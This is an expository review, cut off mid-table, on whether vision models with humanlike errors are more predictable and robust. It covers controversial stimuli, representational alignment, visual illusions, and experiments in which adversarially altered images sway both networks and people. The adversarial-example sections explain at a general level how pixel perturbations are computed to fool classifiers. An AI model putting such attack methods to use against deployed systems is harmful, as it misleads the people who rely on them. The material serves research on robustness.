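Xu and colleagues write that a model with humanlike errors is more predictable in use, and that its failures are more acceptable because they mirror the limits of human perception. Their data support part of this, since one person's errors are a better guide to another person's errors than to any model's. But nobody in the experiment made a forecast, so it did not test whether such a model is more predictable in use.

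### Pictures that divide robust classifiers

A harder test than adding noise or blur is to search for pictures on which models disagree, called *controversial stimuli*. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) did this with four adversarially trained classifiers in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. In adversarial training, developers repeatedly look for tiny changes to a picture that would change the classifier's answer, and train it to keep the right one. This had seemed a promising route to humanlike vision, partly because pictures designed to sway such classifiers can sway people too. However, the 2021 comparison had already found that while stronger adversarial training made networks rely more on shape, as people do, it also made them worse at coping with random alterations.

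To make each picture, the researchers picked two classifiers and gave each a different target label, such as "lion" for one and "race car" for the other. A search program adjusted 130 numbers that control an image generator until each classifier gave a high probability to its own target. Because the generator had learned from photographs, the pictures contained object-like forms rather than static. The researchers made three pictures for each combination of six classifier pairs and 56 ordered label pairs, for a total of 1,008. Sixty people each judged 168 pictures, choosing between the two target labels and saying how sure they were, so every picture received ten judgments.

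On pictures designed to make two classifiers disagree, the four classifiers matched people's choices 51.3%, 50.8%, 49.3% and 48.6% of the time. These scores had to average 50% whatever people answered, so the chance-level average is not evidence against the classifiers. The two classifiers in a pair always disagree, and the person must choose one of their two labels, so every answer matches exactly one of them. If people side with the first classifier 58% of the time, they side with the second 42% of the time.

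The individual scores could still have differed. Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one of the classifiers, apart from the usual human variation, and found that this classifier would have matched them 85.5 to 87.9% of the time. The experiment therefore shows that none of the four was much more humanlike than the others. People also mostly agreed about the pictures, so the pictures weren't simply ambiguous. Whenever all ten viewers gave the same answer, one of the two classifiers confidently gave a different one.

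Better evidence comes from 17 other adversarially trained classifiers that weren't used to make the pictures, so nothing forced their average toward 50%. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time, a gap of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11.9 to 16.0). The best of the 17 agreed with people 73.2% of the time, and the researchers found no sign that more robust classifiers agreed better with people. Robustness to tiny changes constrains a classifier only on images very close to natural photographs, and these pictures were changed more than that.

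The 17 classifiers also agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time. On these pictures, a second classifier's answers predicted the first one's no better than a person's did, whereas among the convolutional networks of 2020 a second network's answers were the better predictor. So we can't assume that two networks will share regular errors either.

It is unknown how often such disagreements would arise in ordinary use. The researchers kept the most divisive pictures their search could find, and the search exploited classifiers trained in much the same way as the 17. Nobody has run an equivalent search against an individual person, and doing so might uncover odd judgments in people as well. The comparison with the 17 classifiers is fairer than the one with the original four because the search targeted neither the 17 nor the human viewers.

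Disagreement among people limits how predictable a humanlike system could be on these pictures. The researchers predicted each viewer's choice from the majority vote of the nine others who saw the same picture, and were right 85.0 to 86.8% of the time, depending on which classifier's pictures they used. Human judgments would predict a system about that well if it answered exactly as a randomly chosen person would. A forecaster with only one other person's answer would do worse, at 81.3%. Most users are in that position at best, since they have only their own impression.

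When viewers said they were certain, the other viewers' vote predicted their choice about 93% of the time. If a humanlike system also reported its doubts as people do, users would know when to trust a prediction of its choice. A system that always gave the majority's answer could be even easier to predict, but that would be because it lacked the personal quirks that make people disagree, which would make it more regular than any individual person.

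## Whether models with humanlike representations are more robust

Most of the networks in these experiments failed on different pictures than people did. Developers might try to narrow this gap by changing how a network represents pictures. A network turns each picture into a long list of numbers, called its *representation*, and treats two pictures as similar if their lists are close together. Aligning these representations more closely with people's might also help the network cope with unfamiliar inputs.

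Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, use a theorem and a survey of existing models to conclude that alignment with people is often sufficient, but not necessary, for learning from little data, being robust and generalizing well. This does not directly answer our question, because they studied humanlike representations and robustness rather than humanlike responses and predictability.

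### A student who misunderstands the teacher

Sucholutsky and Griffiths imagine a 16th-century alchemist watching a modern chemist demonstrate a reaction. The alchemist would learn little from the examples because he thinks about substances in the wrong way. The theorem quantifies how much such a mismatch hinders learning.

It describes an agent's representation by the agent's answers to *similarity triplets*, which are yes-or-no questions of the form "Is A closer to B than to C?" For *n* objects there are *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/2 such questions, or 3,420 for 20 objects. The alignment of two agents is the share of these questions they answer the same way.

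Now suppose that a teacher, Alice, sees a new object and wants to tell a student, Bob, where it belongs among *n* objects that both of them know. She can only answer triplet questions, such as whether the new object is closer to the dog than to the car. Each answer lets Bob rule out part of his own mental map. But if his map differs from hers, some of her answers will mislead him. Let ε be the probability that an answer that is true on Alice's map is false on Bob's. The conversation then works like a noisy telegraph line that flips each bit with probability ε, and information theory gives the number of answers that Bob needs, which is at least on the order of

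$$\frac{d \log n}{1 - H(\varepsilon)}, \qquad H(\varepsilon) = -\varepsilon \log_2 \varepsilon - (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

Here *d* is the number of dimensions of the map, and *H* measures how uncertain Bob is about whether an answer has been flipped. If ε is 0.1, *H* is 0.469, and Bob needs 1/(1 − 0.469) ≈ 1.88 times as many answers as he would with a perfect match, so 188 answers instead of 100. He needs about 530 if ε is 0.25 and more than 3,400 if it is 0.4. If ε is 0.5, the answers contain no information about where the object belongs, so he can never learn it.

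Above 0.5, the number of answers Bob needs falls again. If ε is 0.9, he needs 188, the same as at 0.1, because he can reverse every answer Alice gives and be right 90% of the time. The theorem therefore predicts a U-shaped curve, in which students who agree with the teacher very often or very rarely learn faster than those in between.

### The test on 491 models

Sucholutsky and Griffiths looked for this curve in 491 existing vision models, all trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. They measured each model's alignment against more than 425,000 similarity judgments from 1,200 people, and compared alignment with accuracy on three harder sets of pictures. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that fool most ImageNet models, ImageNet-R contains things such as paintings, toys and statues, and ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches.

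The table gives the average accuracy of the five models with the highest alignment, the five closest to the average alignment and the five with the lowest. Alignment is the Pearson correlation between people's similarity ratings and the model's.

| Test pictures | Most aligned | Middling | Least aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
| ImageNet-R | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
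| ImageNet-Sketch | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

The order was the same when they measured alignment by triplets, though the gaps were smaller (44.6%, 18.4% and 30.0% on ImageNet-A).

Choosing fifteen models from the extremes and the middle can make a weak trend look strong. The models may also differ in general quality, since a model's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs correlates at 0.81 to 0.86 with its accuracy on the three harder sets. Sucholutsky and Griffiths therefore calculated correlations across all 491 models, correcting for ordinary accuracy. These correlations ranged from about 0.11 to 0.24.

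The corrected figures relate robustness to the *squared distance* of a model's alignment from the average, so a model far below the average counts the same as one far above it. They therefore do not measure whether more alignment goes with more robustness. They are evidence for a U-shaped relationship, which the paper claims only for few-shot learning (learning from a handful of examples) and for changes of style such as sketches, not for ImageNet-A.

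The correlations are also small. The largest, 0.239, accounts for less than 6% of the variation in ImageNet-A accuracy that ordinary accuracy leaves unexplained, or about 2% of the total. Ordinary accuracy is therefore a better guide to how robust a new model will be. Alignment was more informative about few-shot learning, where it could predict about 20% of the variance in how well models learned from one example per category.

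### From the theorem to robustness

The theorem is about learning from a human teacher, so it applies most naturally to a model that learns a new category from a few human labels. Robustness tests don't involve teaching the model anything new. Sucholutsky and Griffiths extend the result to changed conditions by assuming that the change doesn't affect the teacher, but people also do worse when pictures are badly blurred or noisy. They define an adversarial example as the object on which student and teacher disagree most, so it is unsurprising that closer agreement protects the student. They acknowledge that practical tests count wrong labels instead, and that this may weaken the effect.

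Their proof for adversarial examples also treats disagreements as independent, like tosses of a biased coin. Real disagreements are likely to cluster. A model that classifies images by texture will tend to misclassify many pictures with misleading textures, and an attacker can look for such clusters.

The theorem also has trouble explaining why the least aligned models perform well. It predicts this only if those models *reverse* human judgments, placing together the things that people find least alike. If their judgments are merely unrelated to people's, they should agree with people on about half the triplets and perform worst of all. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) compared seven models with human ratings from the same source that Sucholutsky and Griffiths used. Average correlations ranged from 0.09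 to 0.48, so the least aligned models' judgments were nearly unrelated to people's, and none were reversed. The two studies used different models, but these results suggest that the left side of the U has some other explanation.

The correlations also don't show that alignment causes robustness. Sucholutsky and Griffiths found that training on a larger version of ImageNet seems to raise both alignment and few-shot performance, and the extra data might well improve robustness too. Many of the 491 models are closely related and have similar scores, so they provide less evidence than 491 unrelated models would.

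Alignment with human judgments can also be a side effect of other training choices. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) describes networks that learned to sort ImageNet photographs into 2 to 64 broad classes, without seeing any human similarity judgments. These networks matched those judgments better than every other network in the comparison. If such a network also proved robust, we could not tell whether its humanlike representation or its training on broad classes made it so.

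"Often sufficient" describes a tendency, which is weaker than strict sufficiency, and the five most aligned models still misclassified 40% of the pictures in ImageNet-A. The thesis's other claim, that alignment isn't necessary, is better supported. The least aligned models did better than the moderately aligned ones on all three tests, and the adversarially trained classifiers that Reznik and colleagues studied resist tiny alterations but often disagree with people.

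Alignment is also a weaker guide to performance on data unlike the data used to measure it. Sucholutsky and Griffiths measured alignment on pictures of everyday objects, and it predicted few-shot learning best on similar pictures, less well on gray images of clothing, and worst on handwritten digits. They argue that for problems such as protein folding, a model should match the laws of the system rather than human ideas about it.

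### Training models on human judgments

The best way to test whether alignment causes robustness is to make an existing model more aligned and compare it with the original. *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) describes several groups' attempts to do this. Fel and colleagues (2022) trained networks to rely on the parts of a picture that people had judged important, without losing accuracy on the original task. Muttenthaler and colleagues (2023) adjusted models' representations to fit human similarity judgments. A simple adjustment made the models worse at other tasks, apparently because it disturbed fine distinctions they had already learned. A version that protected those distinctions maintained or slightly improved performance.

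In *When does perceptual alignment benefit vision representations?*, Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained models on people's judgments of which images look alike, taking into account features such as layout and camera position. The aligned models did better than the originals at counting objects, finding particular items and dividing pictures into regions. They report that performance was widely preserved on specialized off-distribution material such as medical images, which suggests that alignment did little harm there but doesn't show that it helped.

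The most detailed study is by Muttenthaler and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025). They argue that vision models capture similarities within a category, such as dog breeds, but miss broader ones. One network placed lizards near some plants and fruits because of their texture, color or background, whereas people group lizards with other animals.

Their method, AligNet, starts from 4.7 million human choices about 1,854 pictures of objects. For each choice, a person saw three pictures and picked the odd one out. The researchers adjusted a large model, the "teacher", to imitate these choices, including how uncertain people were. The teacher's agreement with people rose from 44.2% to 61.7%, where guessing would give 33.3% and the human ceiling is 66.7%. The researchers then used the teacher to generate judgments on 10 million new triplets of ImageNet photographs. They trained other models, the "students",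 to reproduce those judgments, with a penalty for moving too far from their original settings.

The students became much more humanlike. In a new test, 473 people compared broadly different things. The original models agreed with the majority choice 35 to 57% of the time. The aligned models agreed with it 66 to 69% of the time, more often than individual people, who agreed with the majority of the others 62% of the time.

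They also became more robust, though by varying amounts:

- On ImageNet-A, accuracy rose by 5.6 percentage points on average, and by up to 9.5 points in the main comparison.
- On BREEDS, a benchmark where a model might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and then face poodles, every model improved.
- On noisy or blurred pictures and on artistic renditions, the average gains were only 1.8 and 1.4 points, and the models called SigLIP, which learn from pictures and text, got slightly worse.
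- For SigLIP2, a newer and stronger model, the effect on the ImageNet robustness tests was negligible or even harmful.

The BREEDS result is less impressive than it first appears, because the pictures for both BREEDS and alignment came from ImageNet. The aligned models had therefore learned to place different breeds of dog close together before they were tested.

The models that gained least tended to be those that were already good. This makes sense if human judgments supply something weaker models lack, but it also means the benefit may shrink as models improve.

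Training on more human data does not necessarily make a model better. Students trained directly on the 4.7 million human choices, without the teacher, were usually worse than the original models at recognizing ImageNet categories from one example. They seem to have overfitted to the 1,854 pictures.

### Human judgments or a better teacher

A student model might improve because its teacher was adjusted to match human choices or because the teacher was already a strong model. To separate these explanations, Muttenthaler and colleagues trained other students with the same teacher before that adjustment. At learning categories from a single example, these students performed much closer to the aligned students than the original models did. The researchers conclude that most of the aligned students' gain came from the teacher and the training method. The human judgments added a small but statistically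 significant improvement, which appeared in 80 of 110 combinations of model and dataset.

The human judgments changed the representations. The researchers asked 49 people to rate the similarity of 200 pairs of pictures, chosen because an aligned student and its unaligned counterpart differed most on how similar they were. All 49 gave higher average ratings to the pairs that the aligned student represented as similar. The unaligned student's representations seemed to depend more on superficial features, such as whether a picture was in color.

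But the reported comparison with unaligned students covers learning from one example and judging similarity, not the robustness tests. We therefore know that the whole procedure usually improved robustness, but not how much of the improvement came from human judgments. As indirect evidence, the researchers point out that some students outperformed their own teacher on part of BREEDS, which suggests that they gained something other than its general ability. That could have been the human information or the extra training in grouping ImageNet pictures.

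Two further results show that models can be about equally aligned but differ greatly in robustness. After alignment, an ordinary vision transformer matched people's odd-one-out choices 60.5% of the time and got 15.2% of ImageNet-A right, while a SigLIP model of the same size matched 62.5% of choices and got 37% of ImageNet-A right. A CLIP model of that size, without this alignment training, got 50% in an earlier survey that the researchers cite. The researchers also trained a network from scratch on the teacher's judgments alone. It matched people's choices almost as well as the other aligned models and did nearly as well on much of BREEDS, but it did far worse on the ImageNet robustness tests. Humanlike similarity judgments were not enough for robustness on these tests without the abilities the other models had gained from earlier training.

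*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compared nine AligNet models with their originals and confirmed that the AligNet models were more humanlike. They agreed with human odd-one-out choices 57.9% of the time, against 48.0% for the originals. In eight of the nine, alignment also made the representation more like those of other models. If similar representations lead to similar errors, this could help someone who uses one model to predict another's behavior. The comparison did not test robustness, and no one seems to have independently replicated the robustness gains yet.

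### Robust models can be harder to predict

Google DeepMind (2025) presented the *Nature* paper as a step toward more intuitive and trustworthy AI systems. Greater accuracy on difficult pictures is a good reason to trust a system more, but it doesn't necessarily make the system easier to predict.

A gain in robustness can make a system less predictable, as the ImageNet-A results from Sucholutsky and Griffiths illustrate. For a forecaster who knows only each group's average accuracy, the expected Brier score (lower is better) is 0.599 × 0.401 ≈ 0.240 for the most aligned models, 0.213 for the least aligned and 0.092 for the middling ones. The most aligned models are the most robust but also the hardest to forecast, and the middling ones are the easiest because they are wrong nine times in ten.

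A forecaster who looks at each picture might predict errors better for the aligned models than for the originals, particularly if the pictures the aligned models still get wrong are also hard for people. To test this directly, researchers could ask people to predict whether a model will label each picture correctly, for both the original model and its aligned version, and compare the Brier scores. Neither Sucholutsky and Griffiths nor Muttenthaler and colleagues did this.

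Muttenthaler and colleagues compared each model's uncertainty about the odd one out with the time people took to choose. For broad comparisons, the correlation was between −0.01 and 0.18 before alignment and about 0.5 afterwards. A person who finds such a comparison difficult therefore has some reason to expect an aligned model to be unsure too. No one has yet shown that this helps people predict mistakes in practical tasks.

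Robustness and humanlike errors are also different goals. Muttenthaler and colleagues write that human judgment is full of flaws and suggest finding ways to learn from human knowledge without copying human imperfections. But those imperfections are worth copying for someone who wants to predict a machine by imagining what a person would do. A model with human knowledge but without human flaws might be more useful, though its remaining errors would be less like ours.

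In *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) showed people visual explanations of a *feature*, a pattern that part of a network responds to, and asked them to predict where in a new picture the feature would become active. People did consistently worse with models that had learned without labels, and with large general-purpose vision models, than with models trained on labeled pictures.

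*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) compared interpretability scores for six vision models with several kinds of human alignment. The scores correlated strongly with alignment on broad similarities, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass, but not on fine ones, such as those between two species of butterfly. They did not correlate with performance on practical tasks. The result for broad similarities is encouraging for methods like AligNet, which mostly improve alignment on those. But six models is a very small sample, in which a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to pass the usual test of statistical significance. Predicting a network's features is also easier than predicting its answers, because someone who can tell where it will detect fur still has to work out whether it will label the picture "cat".

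## Illusions and adversarial images that fool people

A system that closely copied human perception would also copy its mistakes. People see motion in some still pictures and see some lines of equal length as unequal. Experiments since 2018 have shown that some image changes that fool neural networks can also sway people. Critics can therefore object that human perception is too unreliable a model for machines. Whether this matters for predictability depends on who has to forecast the mistakes and whether they can.

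### How the checker-shadow illusion works

In a 1995 picture by the vision scientist Edward Adelson, a cylinder casts a shadow across a checkerboard. A dark square outside the shadow and a light square inside it are the same shade of gray on the page, yet the one outside looks much darker to nearly everyone.

The light a surface sends to the eye is the light falling on it multiplied by the share it reflects. Suppose the dark square reflects 30% of the light and receives 100 units, while the light square reflects 60% but receives only 50 units in the shadow. Both send 30 units to the eye. To recognize objects in changing light, people need to know what share a surface reflects. The visual system therefore estimates the lighting from cues such as the soft edge of the shadow and the shades of neighboring squares, then in effect divides by it, which gives 30/100 = 30% for the dark square and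 30/50 = 60% for the light one. This account is simplified, and vision scientists still argue about the details.

Both estimates would be right for a real checkerboard, and they mislead us only when we are asked about the ink on the page. *The Illusion-Illusion* (Ullman, 2024) similarly argues that most illusions come from a system that gets most things right most of the time.

A scientist who understands the checkerboard illusion can draw a new checkerboard and predict what people will say about it. The people looking at it can't tell that anything is wrong, and learning the truth doesn't change what they see. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because one ends in arrowheads and the other in forks. Watanabe (2026) notes in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* that the lines still look unequal after one has measured them.

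This limits what users can achieve by imagining themselves in a machine's place. Suppose a humanlike system answers that the first square is darker 95% of the time, and otherwise correctly answers that the two are the same. A user who has never heard of the illusion looks at the picture and gives "darker" a 95% chance. This is an excellent forecast of the answer, with an expected Brier score of 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.048. But the user also thinks that "darker" is correct, and so gives the system a 95% chance of being right when the true chance is 5%. The expected score for that forecast is

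0.95 × (0.95 − 0)² + 0.05 × (0.95 − 1)² ≈ 0.858,

which is far worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by always saying 50%. A scientist who knows the illusion scores about 0.048 on both forecasts.

Researchers can therefore predict some errors that users can't. Humanlike generalization helps untrained users predict a system's answers, but it doesn't help them predict whether those answers are right when they would make the same errors themselves. Ullman says we might not want a self-driving car to misjudge what it sees the way people do.

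### Showing adversarial images to people

An *adversarial example* is an input deliberately altered to make an observer misjudge it. To make one for a network, an attacker calculates how each pixel affects the network's answer, then changes the pixels slightly to make a wrong label more likely. Nobody can do this calculation for a brain, so experimenters show people pictures made to fool networks.

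Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) used ten networks to make the pictures for *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. Some of the networks first blurred each picture roughly as the eye does. In the main test, the researchers changed pixels by up to 32 levels on a scale from 0 to 255. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by flashes of random patterns, and then chose between two labels such as "cat" and "dog". As a control, the researchers flipped the pattern of changes upside down before adding it to the picture.

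People made more mistakes on the adversarial pictures than on the controls. They also saw pictures for which neither label was right, such as an airplane altered to make the networks more likely to label it a dog. The changes to these pictures were slightly larger, up to 40 levels. More than half the time, people chose the label that the alteration favored, so the alteration did more than make the picture harder to see.

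The effect was much smaller in people than in machines. The alterations succeeded 57 to 89% of the time on two networks that were not used to make them. The best figure for people comes from *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), by the same team with new members. In an experiment with the same design and number of participants, the alterations raised the error rate by about 4 to 9 percentage points over the controls. Elsayed and colleagues found that people with unlimited time generally still gave the right label.

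Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time pressure and made the changes much smaller. People looked at two nearly identical versions of a picture for as long as they liked and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. In one experiment, with 389 participants, the picture might show an omelet, with one version altered toward "cat" and the other toward "truck". Changes ranged from 2 to 16 levels. In this experiment and two similar ones, people chose the version that the networks scored higher for the category in question roughly 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance.

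When pictures were changed by only 2 levels, people made the choice the alteration favored on 52% of trials. A network that was not used to make the pictures did so on 85.3%. Relative to the 50% chance level, the effect on the network was about 18 times as large as the effect on people. A forecaster who knew which choice each alteration favored would get an expected Brier score of 0.125 for the network's choices and 0.2496 for a person's, compared with 0.25 for always forecasting 50%.

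The participants also did not think that an omelet was a cat. When asked what a single picture showed, they made relatively few errors, even with changes of 16 levels. The experiment is good evidence that people and networks are sensitive to some of the same patterns, but citing it to show that people are fooled in the same way as networks would be misleading.

### Larger changes found with robust networks

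*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) found a far larger effect. The researchers altered photographs using adversarially trained networks, which resist small changes. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 119 people saw the pictures for 200 milliseconds each and chose among nine labels, such as dog, frog and crab. With the largest changes in the main range, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original photograph. When the researchers targeted a particular wrong label, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Changes made with an ordinary network barely affected people's answers. Varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference.

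The researchers limited the overall size of each change to 30, measured by squaring the change to every color value, adding up the squares and taking the square root. Color values run from 0 to 1, and two ordinary photographs are typically about 130 apart on this scale. Random changes of up to 30 rarely affect people's answers. A change of 30 shifts each value by about 20 levels out of 255 if it is spread evenly over a picture's 150,528 values. The shift is nearly 200 levels per value if only 1% of them change, which is enough to draw something visible.

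It is therefore unclear whether these pictures fool people or have become pictures of something else. Elsayed and colleagues raised this problem in 2018, warning that experiments giving people unlimited time would need a better standard of truth than human labels. Gaziv and colleagues score answers against the original photograph's label, which doesn't resolve the problem. They did show that the size of the change alone doesn't explain the effect, since blending in a photograph of the target animal within the same size limit had no effect.

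| Experiment | Viewing time | Size of change | Effect on people | Effect on networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues, 38 people | 63–71 ms | Up to 32 levels (40 when neither label was right) | About 4–9 points more errors than controls | 57–89% of alterations succeeded |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, 389 people | Unlimited | Up to 2 levels | Chose as predicted on 52% of trials (chance 50%) | Chose as predicted on 85.3% of trials |
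| Gaziv and colleagues, 119 people | 200 ms | About 20 levels on average | About 90% of answers changed | Robust networks needed about half as large a change for the same effect |

The human figure in the last row comes from using a robust network and a fairly large change to the images. It shows that people's judgments can be overturned, but not that they are as fragile as an ordinary network's.

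The 90% may also overstate the problem such pictures pose for a user. If most people who look at the altered picture see a bird, a user who looks at it will expect a humanlike system to answer "bird". That answer would surprise only someone who had seen just the original. By contrast, when a tiny change makes an ordinary network answer "ostrich" to a picture of a school bus, a user usually can't predict that answer by looking at the altered picture.

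Researchers disagree about how well people can predict a machine's labels for adversarial images. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could anticipate the labels for many kinds of adversarial image, including patterns that look like television static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, replied that the agreement between people and machines was weak and came partly from educated guesses based on features such as color. When they controlled for the choice of images and labels, agreement fell almost to chance. Their result seems the better guide to practice, because users have no short list of labels to choose from.

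### Follow-up experiments on monkeys and handwritten digits

*Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues, 2025) used an artificial neural network to alter activity in the visual cortex of three monkeys. The researchers fitted the network to one day's recordings, used it overnight to design changes to new pictures, and showed the monkeys these pictures the next day. At one recording site, the original pictures produced 54 to 294 electrical pulses a second, while the changed ones produced an average of 514, with little effect on neighboring sites. The network predicted fairly well which patterns of activity would be easiest to produce, but overestimated how strong they would be. The researchers describe the changes as nearly imperceptible, but they measured neurons rather than judgments, so we don't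 know whether the changed pictures would have looked any different to a person.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, looked for pictures that people disagree about. They generated handwritten digits that were on the border between two answers for one network, or that two networks classified differently, for example as a 3 and a 7. After excluding people who failed attention checks, they had 116,715 answers from 246 people. People gave clearly mixed answers for more than half of the pictures.

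Before training on human answers, a typical network's uncertainty barely predicted which digits people would disagree about (a correlation of 0.08). After training, the correlation rose to 0.74. Further training on one person's answers improved predictions of that person's choices by about five percentage points, and it helped for 241 of the 246 people. Someone who sees a clear 3 may not suspect that the next viewer will see a 7, but a model trained on other people's answers can predict that disagreement.

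### Illusions in vision-language models

Vision-language models have learned from text that includes many explanations of famous illusions. A model that answers as people do may be misled by the picture, or it may recognize the figure and repeat what people say about it. A model that only recognizes the figure may give the same answer after a small change removes the illusion.

In 2024, Ullman tested eight models on ten illusions. He paired each illusion with a look-alike that should fool nobody, such as Müller-Lyer arrows whose shafts differ greatly in length, or an ordinary duck in place of the famous duck-rabbit. The leading models of the time, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini, recognized the illusions but also reported most of the look-alikes as illusions. They reported nearly all of the look-alikes as illusions when the question began by calling the picture a visual illusion. Ullman tested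 no people, but the look-alikes are so obvious that this hardly weakens the result.

Newer models still have trouble with illusions. *Seeing Is Believing?* (2026) tested more than 20 models on over 1,000 questions about illusions and visual oddities, and reports that their perception differs fundamentally from people's. *Can LVLMs Uncover the Truth Behind Visual Illusions?* (Zhao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) used real-world illusions and found that the models reasoned less well than their reputation suggested. But a forecaster can't tell from an overall score whether a model makes the human mistake, because there are many ways to get a question wrong.

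Watanabe's experiment comes closer to answering this. He made 300 new drawings of 25 illusions. In some, he reversed the misleading elements so that the illusion should favor the other answer, and in others he removed them. He collected 460,800 answers from two current models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, each with step-by-step "thinking" on and off.

The model's answers depended heavily on the wording of the question. When Watanabe asked which line was *actually* longer, or an equivalent question, Sonnet with thinking gave the illusory answer 0.6% of the time. When he stated the truth and asked how the picture *looked*, it gave the illusory answer 87% of the time. Forecasters could predict these answers well if they knew both the drawing and the wording, but not from the drawing alone.

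The illusory answers also depended partly on the drawing. When the prompt included the truth and Sonnet with thinking chose one side, it chose the side the illusion favored 85% of the time. Always answering "top" would give 50%, because reversing a drawing also reverses the side the illusion favors. Haiku without thinking scored 55%, close to chance.

But the models matched people inconsistently. Sonnet with thinking answered in the same direction as people every time on the Müller-Lyer and checker-shadow drawings, but only 46% of the time on the Ponzo illusion, in which converging lines make one of two equal bars look longer. In the Kanizsa figure, notched discs make people see a triangle. When Watanabe turned the notches outward, which makes the triangle disappear for people, the models still reported a triangle in 90 to 100% of cases. A user who had seen Sonnet give humanlike answers to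 the first two illusions would have been wrong to expect them on the other two.

Watanabe collected no human data, and he acknowledges that the models may simply have learned how people describe such figures. Their good answers about physical fact are also weak evidence, because in the illusions that ask for a comparison, the two things were always equal. A model could have recognized the figure and answered "same" from memory. Watanabe also drew some pictures with a real 10% difference, and the models usually noticed it, but those pictures lacked the misleading elements. Ullman's arrows with unequal shafts would be a better check on the newer models.

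### Are human failures rarer, milder and better mapped?

Defenders of humanlike generalization can grant that people make perceptual mistakes and reply that these are rarer, milder and better understood than a machine's.

The experiments support "rarer" for ordinary use. Random changes as large as those Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo used hardly affect people, so the damaging ones should almost never occur by accident. The comparison is less certain when someone is searching for damaging pictures. An attacker with full access to a network can search it directly. Among the four robust classifiers that Reznik and colleagues compared, changes of at most 4 levels cut accuracy from 71.0% to 42.2% in the weakest and from 79.7% to 62.3% in the strongest. Attacks on people have only been designed using substitutes for human vision, so the measured effects are lower bounds. Mathematicians can also prove that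 small changes won't alter some networks' answers, but nobody can prove this for a person.

"Milder" describes the effect of the subtle changes, which made an omelet look very slightly more like a cat without stopping people from recognizing it, but not that of the larger ones, which led people to report a different animal. None of these experiments measured harm, which depends on what someone does with the answer. Veerabadran and colleagues warn that a small bias could still matter if it affected millions of people, but they did not test whether such alterations could change, for example, how trustworthy a politician looks.

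Human failures are better documented where scientists have had time to study them. Franz Müller-Lyer described his illusion in 1889, so engineers could look it up before building a system that shared it. But neither intuition nor a century of illusion research led researchers to expect the images that changed 90% of people's answers. Researchers used a robust network to find them, and the errors of another such network roughly predicted how people would respond, although people needed changes about twice as large. So far, the best way to predict these human errors is to combine a network that shares some of them with experiments that measure where it differs from people.

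## Whether people can foresee an AI system's successes and failures

Most of the image experiments compared errors without asking anyone to predict them. Other researchers have tested prediction more directly, by showing people some of an AI system's answers and asking where it will succeed next, or by paying people according to how well they judge when to rely on it. Most of the systems tested this way are language models, and most of the participants are members of the public recruited online.

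### What people infer from one answer

Someone who sees a chatbot solve a college physics problem will probably expect it to do elementary arithmetic, because a person who could do the physics could do the arithmetic. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied such inferences in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgments about questions from 79 tasks, including law, chemistry and logic puzzles.

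For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the first answer did not change people's estimates about the second. The researchers therefore concentrated on pairs that were likely to change those estimates, and trained several programs to predict which pairs would. The best was BERT, a small and fairly old language model, with an AUC of 0.81. Given one pair that changed people's estimates and one that didn't, BERT ranks the first higher 81% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and a rule based only on whether the first answer was right got 60%.

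People's expectations are therefore quite regular, but they can still be wrong. After seeing Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, answer an economics question correctly, people became more confident that it could solve an arithmetic problem, but it got the problem wrong. The model also kept track of the players in one soccer puzzle but failed on a nearly identical one.

A more capable model can be less useful if people misjudge what it can do. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. A user might correctly use the first only for arithmetic but assume that the second can do all three. The first model would then answer all its questions correctly, while the second would get a third wrong if the user asked it equal numbers of each kind.

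To see how well real models match people's expectations, the researchers scored them in a way that depends on the cost of mistakes. Suppose that relying on a wrong answer costs a user α times as much as a right answer gains. The user should then rely on the model only if its chance of being right is above α/(1 + α), which is 50% if α is 1 and 99% if α is 99. The score is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\,y\,b + \alpha(1-y)(1-b)\,\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\,y + \alpha(1-y)\,\right]}$$

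*y* is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and *b* is the probability a person would give the model of answering correctly after seeing one of its other answers. A score of 1 would mean that people correctly predicted every success and failure with complete certainty. The table shows four of the eight models.

| Model | 50% threshold | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
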